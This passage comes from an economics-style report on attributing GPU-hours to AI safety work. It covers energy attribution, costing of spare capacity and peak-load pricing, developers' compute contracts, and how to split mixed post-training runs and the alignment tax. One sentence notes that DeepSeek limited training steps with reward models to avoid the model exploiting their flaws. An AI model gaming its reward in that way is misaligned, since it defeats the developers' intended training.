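Most of the error comes from energy use that the requests share. At each step the chip reads the model's weights from memory once, however many requests are in the batch. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one step of a small model on an H100 used 2.66 joules with one request and 9.15 joules with 256. That implies about 2.6 joules of shared energy per step, plus roughly 0.025 joules for each request.

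With this structure, the Shapley value for request *i* has a simple form:

*φᵢ* = *eᵢ* + Σ *a*/*mₖ*.

Here *eᵢ* is the energy the request adds by itself, *a* is the shared energy of a step, *mₖ* is the number of requests in step *k*, and the sum covers every step the request takes part in. Each request is assigned the energy of its own work and an equal share of the energy of every weight reading it uses. The calculation doesn't require running every subset of requests, which would mean over four billion subsets for 32 requests.

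The team checked the formula against Shapley values from 529,513 runs, covering seven models and three chip generations. For up to 256 requests starting together, its error was 0.4 to 4.3%, compared with 13.4 to 61.3% for a token rule that weights output tokens five times as heavily as input tokens. Staggered arrivals were harder because removing one request changes which others run together, so the team simulated the scheduler. The formula's error was then 0.5 to 6.4%, compared with 20.6 to 71.7% for the token rule. These percentages count each misplaced joule twice, once as an overcharge and once as an undercharge, so the share of energy charged to the wrong request is half as large.

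Activity-based costing would get close to the same answer with two cost pools, one for reading the model's weights and one for the work specific to each request. A single rate can't, because the shared part, reading the weights, ranged from 11% to 90% of the energy depending on the requests and the batch size. Each model and chip also needs its own rates.

Both studies are limited guides to dividing the cost of a cluster. They cover answering requests rather than training, and they used replayed requests rather than live traffic. They measure the chips' energy, which is 60 to 75% of a server's power according to the first study's sources, but leave out the chips' purchase price, which is usually a far larger cost.

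Thomas's objection applies too. The researchers measured the energy of each subset, but their "error" is the distance from the Shapley value, which they chose as their standard of fairness. They left idle power out of the first study on the grounds that no request causes it, but the second included the idle power drawn while requests were running, which was 24 to 46% of the energy. They also treated each request as a separate participant. If the participants were users instead, a user with ten requests in a step would be assigned no more of the energy for reading the weights than a user with one.

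### Noreen's conditions

An activity-based charge looks like an answer to a practical question: how much would the company save by dropping this work? In 1991 Eric Noreen worked out when it really is one. Pereira (2004), in *Towards a Conceptual Foundation of Activity-Based Costing*, lists the three conditions:

1. The total cost divides into independent pools, each of which depends on only one activity.
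2. The cost in each pool is strictly proportional to the amount of that activity.
3. The amount of each activity is the sum of what the individual products use.

Clusters don't meet the first condition because their cost pools affect one another. Saving a run's progress more often uses more storage and network capacity but reduces the hours lost to failures. A cheaper network leaves chips idle more often, which moves cost from the network pool to the chip pool.

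In several cost pools, cost is not proportional to use. Failure costs grow faster than use, and network cost depends on peak use. Each batch of requests uses a fixed 2.6 joules, plus energy for each request. Chips are ordered by the thousand under multi-year contracts, so using 4% fewer chip-hours in one quarter saves almost nothing on them.

Clusters come closest to meeting the third condition. When jobs have chips to themselves, their GPU-hours add up to the total. But 256 requests processed in one step share a single reading of the weights, although each would need its own if it ran alone. The mixed run falls further short of the condition because all 20 million of its GPU-hours served both safety and capability.

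Later work made the requirements stricter. Pereira reports that Bromwich and Hong looked for the properties production must have to satisfy Noreen's conditions, and that one such property is that making products together saves nothing. The mixed run fails this requirement because it saves 5 million hours. In *Activity-based costing systems and incremental costs*, Bromwich and Hong call the full set of conditions extensive.

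So cancelling the safety-only experiments would save the company much less than the $10.1 million charged to them. This quarter it would save at most the $0.9 million of electricity and perhaps a little storage, because the chips, links and engineers would remain. The charge is more informative when the company decides how large its next cluster should be, because it can then order fewer chips. In an earlier comment summarized by Management And Accounting Web, Noreen accepted that all costs might count as variable, but only for decisions about capacity, and even then he doubted that every capacity cost varies with scale.

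## Safety experiments on spare and preemptible capacity

Half of the invented company's safety-only experiments, or 2 million GPU-hours, ran on preemptible capacity. If those chips would otherwise have been idle, it is debatable whether the experiments cost the company anything. An accountant might charge the same $3.00 an hour as for any other job. An economist would use the *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative use the company gave up.

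### Four prices for the same hours

Charging the full average rate treats the experiments like all other work. The company paid for the chips, the researchers used them, and nobody has to guess how the chips would otherwise have been used. At this rate, the 2 million hours cost $6 million, and all of them count toward the safety share.

The company could instead charge the market price of interruptible compute. Cloud companies rent out spare machines cheaply on the condition that they can take them back. Google Cloud's *Spot VMs* advertises discounts of up to 91% on many types of machine, including GPUs. In June, the discounts on five offers of Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips in GPU Cost's *Best spot & community GPU prices* (2026) ranged from 45% to 81%. At a 70% discount, which is larger than four of those five, the 2 million hours count as 0.6 million.

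Those discounts apply to the on-demand price, which customers pay when they rent without a commitment. A developer with long contracts may pay much less. Amazon's interruptible price for an H100 was $3.37 an hour, more than the invented company's full rate of $3.00. The 0.6 million therefore depends on applying the market's discount to the company's own rate instead of using the market's price.

The discount can also disappear. GPU Cost lists Amazon's B200 at $2.69 an hour for interruptible use and $14.24 on demand. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes customers competing to pay $14 an hour for interruptible B200s at Amazon. A company that uses market prices should give the date of those prices.

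A third option is to charge only for the extra electricity. The safety-only experiments used $0.9 million of electricity, so the preemptible half used about $0.45 million. In the university cluster described earlier, idle chips drew roughly a fifth as much power as busy ones. At that ratio, the company would have saved about $0.36 million by not running the preemptible experiments, equal to the charge for 0.12 million hours at the full rate.

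The last option is to charge the value of the best work the experiments displaced. If nobody else wanted the chips, the charge is zero. Preemptible jobs give way to higher-priority work, but they can still displace other preemptible jobs. Suppose a capability team had jobs waiting that could have used 0.5 million of the hours, and the company valued those jobs at $2 an hour after paying for electricity. The charge would then be $1 million, the same as for 0.33 million hours at the full rate.

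| Charge for the preemptible hours | Cost ($ million) | Equivalent hours at the full rate (million) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full average rate | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0% |
| 30% of the full rate | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.6% |
| Extra electricity only | 0.36 | 0.12 | 2.1% |
| Displaced work, if nobody else wanted the chips | 0 | 0 | 2.0% |

The safety share includes the 2 million hours of safety experiments on reserved chips, which count in full under every method.

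The market price is also an opportunity cost if the company could have sold its spare hours. Google can sell them because it is in the business of renting out machines. A developer that rents its chips from someone else can do so only if its contracts allow subletting, and it would have to trust strangers' software on its cluster.

### Peak-load pricing

Electricity and telephone companies have long had capacity that stands idle part of the time. They usually charge for it through *peak-load pricing*, in which users at the busiest times pay for the capacity and everyone else pays only the running cost. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Peak Load Pricing* gives the example of a telephone network built for business hours. Evening calls don't require a bigger network, and carrying them generally costs close to zero. The New Haven railway charged low freight rates for similar reasons.

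Steiner (1957), in *Peak Loads and Efficient Pricing*, analyzed the problem with two periods. Let *b* be the running cost of one unit of use and *β* the cost of one unit of capacity that serves both periods. If demand in the quiet period stays below capacity even at a price of *b*, the efficient prices are

*b* + *β* in the busy period and *b* in the quiet period.

This no longer works if a price of *b* attracts so much quiet-period demand that the quiet period becomes the peak. Both periods then fill the capacity, and the two prices have to satisfy

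*p₁* + *p₂* = 2*b* + *β*.

The split of *β* between periods depends on how much users in each period are willing to pay. The textbook chapter *Peak-load Pricing* also concludes that either peak users pay the whole cost of capacity, or prices make the quantities used in each period equal and there is no longer a peak.

In an imaginary cluster that illustrates the change, each chip costs $4 for one busy hour and one quiet hour together, on top of running costs. Teams want 100,000 chips in busy hours if capacity is free, and 10,000 fewer for each dollar charged for it. Demand in quiet hours falls at the same rate, but from a different starting level.

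| Chips wanted in quiet hours at no capacity charge | Busy-hour charge | Quiet-hour charge | Chips the company should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | $4 | $0 | 60,000 |
| 80,000 | $3 | $1 | 70,000 |
| 100,000 | $2 | $2 | 80,000 |
| 140,000 | $0 | $4 | 100,000 |

In the first row, 20,000 chips are idle in quiet hours, so using one of them costs only electricity. If quiet-hour demand grows to 80,000 chips and the charge stays at zero, teams will want 20,000 more than the company has. They will have to wait, or the company will have to buy chips for work it records as free. When demand is the same in both periods, the efficient charge is the average capacity cost of $2 an hour. Whether the right charge is zero or the full rate therefore depends on the level of demand.

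In the invented quarter, 2 million hours went unused even after the preemptible jobs had run, which suggests that the first row applies and the charge should be close to zero. But those hours may have come when no preemptible jobs were waiting, or in blocks too small for the jobs that were. A better test is whether preemptible jobs regularly had to queue behind one another.

*Peak Load Pricing: Who Should Pay?* (1979), a Caltech working paper, concludes that off-peak users should rarely bear capacity costs, even if average running costs fall at first as output grows. Fortnightly's *Making Sense of Peak Load Cost Allocations* argues that dividing costs in proportion to peak use conflicts with basic economics when adding capacity becomes cheaper at larger scale.

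Utilities also disagree about how to measure a customer's share of peak demand. Fortnightly lists at least six methods. One measures each group's use when total use is highest, and another measures the group's own highest use, whenever that occurs. Preemptible safety jobs might be charged nothing under the first method, since the scheduler stops them when the cluster is busiest. Under the second, they could be charged for several thousand chips if they used that many on one quiet weekend, even though 2 million chip-hours spread over a quarter average only about 900 chips.

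A company can fill idle hours with jobs of little value, so a full cluster does not prove that the charges for compute are right. Vickrey (1971) warned in *Maximum Output or Maximum Welfare?* that judging prices by total output can be seriously misleading when capacity is fixed and demand fluctuates.

An individual safety experiment may fit into a gap in customer demand, but research as a whole cannot. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. A company that uses most of its compute for research must be buying much of its capacity for that purpose.

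### Compute the developer must pay for anyway

A developer may have to pay for a large amount of compute even if it doesn't use it, as Anthropic's S-1, its October 2026 filing to offer shares to the public, shows. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion at Amazon by April 2036. Its minimums at Google and Microsoft, both due by mid-2033, are about $114.5 billion and $44.9 billion, and it owes all three companies "regardless of actual usage". An amendment in November raised Google's minimum to $121.3 billion and the total for the three to $276.2 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) notes that Anthropic pays only as the companies deliver the capacity.

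Once the capacity has arrived, one more experiment on an idle chip adds almost nothing to a bill like this. Even the electricity may cost the developer nothing extra, because cloud prices usually include it. Developers who arrange their own power may commit to that for years too. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's power deals run for 20 years.

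A fall in sales would leave more spare chips for safety experiments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. If many did, safety researchers could run far more experiments at almost no extra cost until the company's compute commitments fell in line with the lower demand.

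In the long run, though, the company chooses how much capacity to have. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for compute once all of it is available. After initial periods ending in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic keeps part of that capacity only because of its safety experiments, the experiments cost as much as that part. Anthropic faces the same choice when it signs new contracts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due in the 12 months after September 2026 at $70.7 billion, less than a tenth of the total.

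For the invented company, the chips alone cost $1.80 an hour. If its planners count on 2 million hours of preemptible safety work every quarter when they order the next cluster, that work adds $3.6 million a quarter to the cost of chips. If they would order the same number of chips anyway, the work adds nothing. The planning documents could show which is true, although the planners may not have considered the question.

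Developers may also have less spare capacity than their commitments suggest. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile. A company that plans this cautiously will usually run short of chips. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and that this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

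Opportunity cost can therefore be higher than the average rate. Suppose the invented company is renting extra chips at $5 an hour, and 2 million hours of research run on chips that could have replaced the extra ones. The research then costs $10 million, equivalent to 3.3 million hours at the full rate. Software can make such substitution easier. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to place its work on different chips across several clouds. But a company can rent extra chips for its busiest hours and still have idle ones at night, so some preemptible hours may be worth little even during a shortage.

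### What the charge should measure

A full-rate charge is a reasonable measure of how much safety research took place, but it can greatly overstate what the company gave up for it. Suppose the safety team had also used the 2 million unused hours and the 6 million hours of spare capacity, returning the chips whenever a large run needed them. At the full rate, the safety share would rise from 4% to 12% without any other project giving up an hour. At 30% of the full rate, the safety share would rise from 2.6% to 5%, and at a zero charge it would stay at 2%.

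Charging nothing for spare capacity has the opposite fault, because it leaves real research out of the report. An experiment on a spare chip can reveal a dangerous flaw just as well as one on a reserved chip. A zero charge would also give a company that wants to publish a higher safety share no reason to offer its idle chips to safety researchers.

Full-rate figures also omit the time researchers lose to interruptions. By default, Google can reclaim an interruptible machine with no notice beyond a shutdown period of up to 30 seconds. Suppose an experiment saves its progress every two hours. Each interruption then loses an hour of work on average, plus perhaps 15 minutes to restart. If interruptions come after every 10 hours of use, an eighth of the logged time is wasted, and 2 million logged hours yield 1.75 million hours of useful work.

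Spare capacity suits tests of many small models, since each test can wait for a free chip, but some experiments can't run on it. If an experiment needs 5,000 chips for a week, that many may never be free for long enough. A safety test that has to wait for chips may also finish too late to affect the model's release. Teams that rely on spare chips get the fewest when the company is busiest, which may be just before a release. Discounting the price of spare capacity by a percentage doesn't account for these limits, because they affect which questions researchers can study as well as how much work they can do.

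The company should publish the actual hours used on reserved and preemptible chips separately, along with the share of preemptible time lost to interruptions. In the hypothetical quarter, it would report 2 million hours of each. Readers could add the two to measure the amount of research, or start with the reserved hours to estimate what the company gave up. A commitment like OpenAI's unfulfilled 20% pledge would be harder to weaken if it specified reserved hours.

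### Chips held ready for safety work

Some idle chips may count as a safety cost. A company might keep 1,000 chips free so that its safety team can investigate a dangerous behavior as soon as someone reports it. This reservation takes up about 2.2 million GPU-hours a quarter, even if the team uses only a tenth of them. Charging safety only for the hours used would miss most of the cost, because the company gives up other uses of the chips by reserving them. Similarly, Google Cloud's *Spot VMs pricing* states that for one family of machines, customers who commit for one or three years owe the monthly fee even if they use nothing.

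The reservation costs less if other teams may borrow the chips. Suppose they borrow 1.2 million of the 2.2 million hours as preemptible capacity, and the company values those hours at 30% of the full rate. That moves 0.36 million hours of the charge from safety to the borrowers, leaving safety with 1.84 million.

Charging idle hours to safety is justified only if the safety team can get the chips when it needs them. Otherwise a company could relabel the spares for its largest training run as safety capacity. An auditor could check who has the right to release the chips and how long urgent safety jobs waited for them. If a product team can take the chips without the safety team's consent, they are ordinary spare capacity, and their idle hours should not count as safety.

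## Post-training runs that mix helpfulness and harmlessness

In the invented quarter, the company could narrow safety's share of the mixed run to between 3 and 8 million GPU-hours only because it was assumed to know how many GPU-hours two other runs would have used. For real runs, developers instead publish how many prompts concerned safety, how the rewards worked and sometimes how long the chips ran.

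### How one run trains both

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning and then reinforcement learning may follow. Preference tuning shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Developers can include safety training at any stage by mixing requests for something dangerous with mathematics problems, coding tasks and everyday questions in the training data.

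Reinforcement learning also needs a score that covers both goals. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using a single reward model. This second neural network predicts which answers people prefer. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's own, and the reward model learned from the rankings. One ranking can reflect usefulness, honesty and harmlessness together, so no part of the score measures safety alone.

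DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety to train the reasoning model it released in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Each general question belonged to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and only that set's reward model scored the answers. The safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness model scored only the final summary.

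With separate sets and separate scores, it may seem easy to charge each purpose for its own part, for instance by the size of its rewards. But DeepSeek's training method mostly cancels out the size. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and training converts the score *rᵢ* of each answer into an advantage,

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − average score of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If the safety model scores eight answers 1 and eight answers 0, their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively. Doubling every score doesn't change the advantages, except for a small effect from the extra rewards for format and language.

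If all 16 answers get the same score, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the question, although writing the answers took just as much compute. Training a model that already refuses reliably could therefore use many GPU-hours on safety prompts while barely changing its weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a method that discards such groups. The method also skips the division by the standard deviation, so doubling a reward does double its effect.

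### Why a training step has no single purpose

Each training step adds up the changes that all the prompts in a batch call for and applies the sum to one set of weights. Let *h* be the change from the helpfulness prompts, *s* the change from the safety prompts and *η* the step size. If *s* points in the direction that raises the safety score fastest, a small step raises that score by about

*η* × (*s*·*s* + *s*·*h*),

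where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model had only two weights, with *s* = (1, 2) and *h* = (3, −1). Then *s*·*s* is 5 and *s*·*h* is 1, so a sixth of the improvement in safety comes from the helpfulness prompts. If *h* were (3, −2) instead, *s*·*h* would be −1, and the helpfulness prompts would undo a fifth of what the safety prompts achieved.

An accountant could credit the 5 and the 1 separately for a single small step. But a run has hundreds or thousands of steps, and each one after the first starts from weights that both kinds of prompt have changed. Common optimizers also scale each weight's change according to its recent gradients, which also depend on both kinds of prompt.

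Olmo 3 is an example of the overlap. The reinforcement learning data for its reasoning models covers mathematics, coding, precise instructions and general chat, with no safety category. Yet the smaller model's safety score rose from 67.7 to 70.7 during that stage. The data may have included some safety prompts, because one of the chat sources was an older data mix that contains them, but there can't have been many.

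Safety data can also affect capability. Ettinger and colleagues added safety data to a test mix of 100,000 reasoning examples. The model's score on a test of chat quality rose from 19 to 33, while its two coding scores fell slightly. Adding ordinary conversations raised the chat score even more, to 38.5. The safety data probably helped because the test mix contained so little conversation, so the effect of safety data on capability depended on the rest of the mix.

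Much of the compute can still be traced to particular prompts. When the larger Olmo model went through reinforcement learning, 20 servers generated answers and 8 updated the weights, and those 8 spent three-quarters of their time waiting for data. Developers could log how long the 20 servers spent on dangerous requests, but this would measure the compute used to answer those requests rather than the compute that made the model safer.

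### Counting safety prompts

Open data mixes make the count easy. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an earlier post-training recipe whose safety prompts Olmo 3 reused.

| Training data | Safety prompts | All prompts | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, supervised | 110,983 | 939,344 | 11.8% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, supervised | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, supervised | 86,224 | 2,253,916 | 3.8% |
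| Olmo 3 Think, preference tuning | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Olmo 3 Think, reinforcement learning | None listed | 104,869 | 0% |

Safety's share fell by two-thirds between the two supervised mixes mainly because the total number of entries grew. Part of that growth is repetition, as one mathematics set in Olmo 3 has about 753,000 entries but repeats each problem 16 times with different solutions. Counting each of those problems once would raise safety's share for the 7B model from 4.0% to about 5.7%.

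Tülu 3's "Safety & Non-Compliance" category also mixes safety with helpfulness. Its 10,983 prompts from the CoCoNot dataset include requests that are incomplete or that no model could fulfill, and teaching a model to ask for missing information is ordinary product work. CoCoNot also includes examples that teach the model not to refuse too much. Without CoCoNot, the category's share is 10.6%, but the other safety sets contain both harmless and harmful requests.

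The length of the examples can matter more than any of this. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports average token counts for the preference data of Olmo 3's non-reasoning models. The safety data has 26,706 pairs, and one large science set has about 26,100. But safety pairs average 1,043 tokens and science pairs about 2,590, so the safety data has only about two-fifths as many tokens.

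The choice between counting prompts and counting tokens also arises in the training software. In a batch with a 100-token refusal and a 900-token program, the refusal has half the influence on the update if the software averages the error within each example first, but only a tenth if it counts every token equally. *Tulu 3* reports that an inconsistency of this kind had caused a performance gap between training setups. The team weighted tokens equally because that generally gave better models, which is a sensible reason but unrelated to cost.

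The same team also trained its smaller model without the safety data. The safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while the average of the eleven other scores went from 57.1 to 56.5. The team concluded that the safety data was generally "orthogonal" to the rest, meaning it had little effect on other skills.

The team could change the amount of safety training and leave everything else about the same, which is good evidence that safety can be a common cost in supervised fine-tuning. The full run took 32 chips for 6 hours, or 192 GPU-hours. If the safety examples were of average length, leaving them out would save about 23 of those hours, the same 11.8% share that safety would be charged if the cost were split by prompts. For a run like this one, charging by use and charging the incremental cost give nearly the same result.

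### Four keys for DeepSeek-R1

Estimates of the split between safety and capability work are less consistent for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's final stage had 1,700 steps, and the company used general questions and the two preference reward models only in the last 400. More steps with these rewards risked teaching the model to exploit flaws in the reward models.

*DeepSeek-R1* lists 41,000 GPU-hours for training the model but does not divide them among stages. If the final stage used all of them and its steps were equally long, the last 400 steps took about 9,600 GPU-hours. This estimate is probably too high, since an earlier reinforcement learning stage must have used some of the hours.

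The calculation below also assumes that the last 400 steps drew evenly on all 146,000 prompts that DeepSeek's table lists for reinforcement learning. Of these, 66,000 are general, and the text mentions 12,000 about harmlessness. The calculation counts the 12,000 as part of the 66,000, although the text could also mean that they are additional.

| Key | Calculation | Safety's part | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
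| Prompts | 12,000 of 146,000 | 8.2% | 790 |
| Tokens | The same prompts, weighted by length of answer | 3.2% | 310 |
| Reward terms | One of four: reasoning, helpfulness, safety, language | 25% | 2,400 |
| Cost of leaving safety out | Depends on whether the run gets shorter | 0–3.2% | 0–310 |

The lengths come from DeepSeek's supervised data, where general answers average 1,420 tokens and mathematics answers 6,094. Refusals may be even shorter than general answers. General questions make up 22% of the examples in that data but only 6% of the tokens, so the gap between the first two rows is typical of reasoning models.

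Counting reward terms is the weakest method, because the result depends on how someone writes the formula. DeepSeek also rewards correct formatting, and listing that reward as a fifth term would cut safety's share from 25% to 20% without changing the training.

The last row depends on what DeepSeek would have done instead, as the incremental cost of the invented run did. Replacing the harmlessness questions with others would have saved nothing, while shortening the run would have saved roughly the time they took. Either way, DeepSeek would not have trained the safety reward model, which is a direct cost of safety that the published costs don't list separately.

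Under all four keys, safety's share of the final stage is less than 2% of the 147,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reports for the whole project. The largest of the four results is almost eight times the smallest, a difference that would matter much more for a company whose mixed runs use a large part of its compute.

### How large post-training has become

Ouyang and colleagues used far less compute to post-train InstructGPT than had gone into pre-training GPT-3, the model they started from. Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). For the largest InstructGPT model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60.

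| Model | Post-training as a share of pre-training | What the comparison counts |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 1.8% | Operations |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 5.3% | Rental cost of chips |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B (2025) | 6% | GPU-hours |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (2025) | 17% | GPU-hours |
| Composer 1.5 (2026) | Over 100% | Compute, unit not given |

The DeepSeek figure compares the $294,000 spent on the R1 project with the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3, whose base model was the starting point for R1. About two-thirds of the $294,000 went to R1-Zero, an experimental model that also wrote some of R1's training data. Excluding R1-Zero lowers the share to 1.6%. Epoch AI raises the same difficulty for any model that learns from a larger model's output, because it is unclear whether to count the larger model's training.

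For the larger Olmo model, the three stages of pre-training took about 1.04 million GPU-hours. Supervised fine-tuning and the first reinforcement learning run took about 64,000. After the first release, the team continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which added 113,000 GPU-hours and nearly tripled the post-training total. These figures exclude preference tuning and most of the evaluation between stages.

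The last row is from Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, which reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute to post-train Composer 1.5 than was used to pre-train its base model. Cursor had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold from the previous version. Larger developers have also shifted toward post-training. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a massive shift from scaling pre-training to scaling reinforcement learning.

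Reinforcement learning's share of training compute will usually be higher when measured in GPU-hours than in operations. It spends most of its time generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35% of their top speed in pre-training and 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, the same number of operations takes twice as many GPU-hours in reinforcement learning.

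Growth in post-training increases the compute that may need dividing. If the invented company doubled its mixed run to 40 million hours and changed nothing else, the safety share could be anywhere from 3% to 37%, compared with 4% to 24% before, depending on how much of the run counted as safety. But much of the recent growth has been in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. Olmo 3 lists no safety prompts in its reinforcement learning data, and DeepSeek used none in the first 1,300 steps of its final stage. Companies could keep the disputed part small by logging steps without safety prompts separately.

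### The alignment tax

GPU-hours don't measure everything a company may give up. After reinforcement learning, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an example of an *alignment tax*, an additional cost of aligning a model, and warned that companies might not adopt a technique with a high tax.

The team greatly reduced the losses, but did not eliminate them, by mixing in more training on GPT-3's original kind of text. This extra training is hard to classify. Judged by content, it is capability training, since the text teaches nothing about safety. But the team needed it only because the rest of the run was damaging the model's other skills, so it is a cost of alignment if we count what the company would save by skipping the alignment work.

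The tax can be far larger for models trained to reason at length. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples. They tried two datasets, one that paired each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, and another that contained long reasoning.

| Version of the model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
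|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model almost harmless, but it lost more reasoning ability than it had gained from reasoning training. The run took ten minutes on eight chips, or about 1.3 GPU-hours, so a compute log would show almost no usage for a change that severely damaged the model's reasoning.

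Safety training may not always reduce a model's skills this much. Huang and colleagues did the safety training last, with no reasoning problems mixed in to preserve those skills. Training another model on the long-reasoning data lowered its score on a difficult science test by only one percentage point, perhaps because a related model had written the data. A third model's score fell by eight points, and the training didn't reduce its harmful answers at all.

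*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports the idea that the source of the data matters. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, rewriting safety examples to resemble the model's own output improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for the short-refusal dataset and kept the model about as safe. Reasoning declined more when the data was further from the model's usual output.

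*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that training on safety data "inevitably" causes. Tülu 3 is a counterexample, since its non-safety scores were slightly higher on average with the safety data than without it. The tax seems to depend on the training method and data mix, so it is a poor basis for estimating the cost of safety in general.

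### Whether lost capability is a cost

An economist would say that it is. If safety training makes a model worse at mathematics, the company has given up something customers would pay for, just as it would by giving up chips. *SAVeR²* (2026) offers a formal measure. If *J(θ₀)* is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and *J(θ)* its performance afterwards, the tax is

*J(θ₀)* − *J(θ)*, or zero if performance has not fallen.

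Measuring the alignment tax as the capability a model loses during safety training leaves out part of the opportunity cost. If the model's reasoning stays level through a safety run of a million GPU-hours, the measured tax is zero, even if a million GPU-hours of reasoning training would have improved the model a lot.

Adding the tax to a safety share has two further problems. First, the company would have to convert test scores into GPU-hours, most obviously by using the compute it would take to win back the lost capability. The incremental cost of 3 million hours in the invented run already includes that compute, because the comparison run had to be equally helpful, so adding the tax would count it twice. Second, a clumsy method has a higher tax, so a company that damaged its model with careless safety training could report a larger sacrifice than one that achieved the same safety without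 damage.

Some losses are also intended. A model trained to refuse to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, for example, may do worse on a biology test. It is more useful to publish test scores from before and after safety training next to the GPU-hours than to convert one into the other.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest a different objection to charging safety for the loss. Reasoning training had raised the proportion of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. If safety training only repairs this damage, one could charge its cost to the reasoning project, as a factory's cleanup costs belong to whatever it was producing. Even after safety training on long reasoning, the model gave harmful answers almost twice as often as it had before reasoning training. Under this view, training counts as safety work only once it makes the model safer than it was originally, so none of the safety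 training in that example would count.

### The case for calling it product cost

Many people would treat the entire mixed run as part of making a product. Customers want a model that does what they ask. Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and they also preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. A commercial developer would therefore have paid for this training even with no interest in safety.

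InstructGPT was also not trained to refuse harmful requests, which the team left to later work. The model made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 and, when asked to be respectful, produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs, but paying customers value both improvements. In a footnote, the team distinguished its work from ordinary commercial fine-tuning by its purpose, which was to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. If purpose is the test, two companies could do identical runs and classify the compute hours differently, one as safety research and the other as product development.

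Companies also accept capability losses to improve the product. DeepSeek rewarded its model for sticking to one language while reasoning, because people find that easier to read. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered coding performance. The loss resembles an alignment tax, but few people would count the training as safety spending.

The argument is convincing for training that customers would notice was missing, such as training a model to follow instructions, admit ignorance and not insult people. It is weaker for training a model to refuse to help with biological weapons, because few customers would discover that this had been left out. A company might still want this training to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity, so a commercial motive is possible here too, but it is harder to distinguish from concern for safety.

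Some rules assign the whole run to capability, which avoids the question of motive. A developer that wants to report part of the run as safety could instead sort its safety prompts by whether a bad answer would harm the user or someone else, and publish the number of tokens in each group. A purely commercial developer would have the least reason to include prompts that protect other people.

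## Evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring: safety cost or product cost

Developers can log testing hours separately from training hours, so evaluation rarely needs an allocation key. The dispute is over whether to count the whole job as a safety cost or a product cost. In the report's hypothetical quarter, counting the 4 million GPU-hours of pre-release evaluation as safety work can raise the safety share from 4% to 8%.

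### Six activities and three questions

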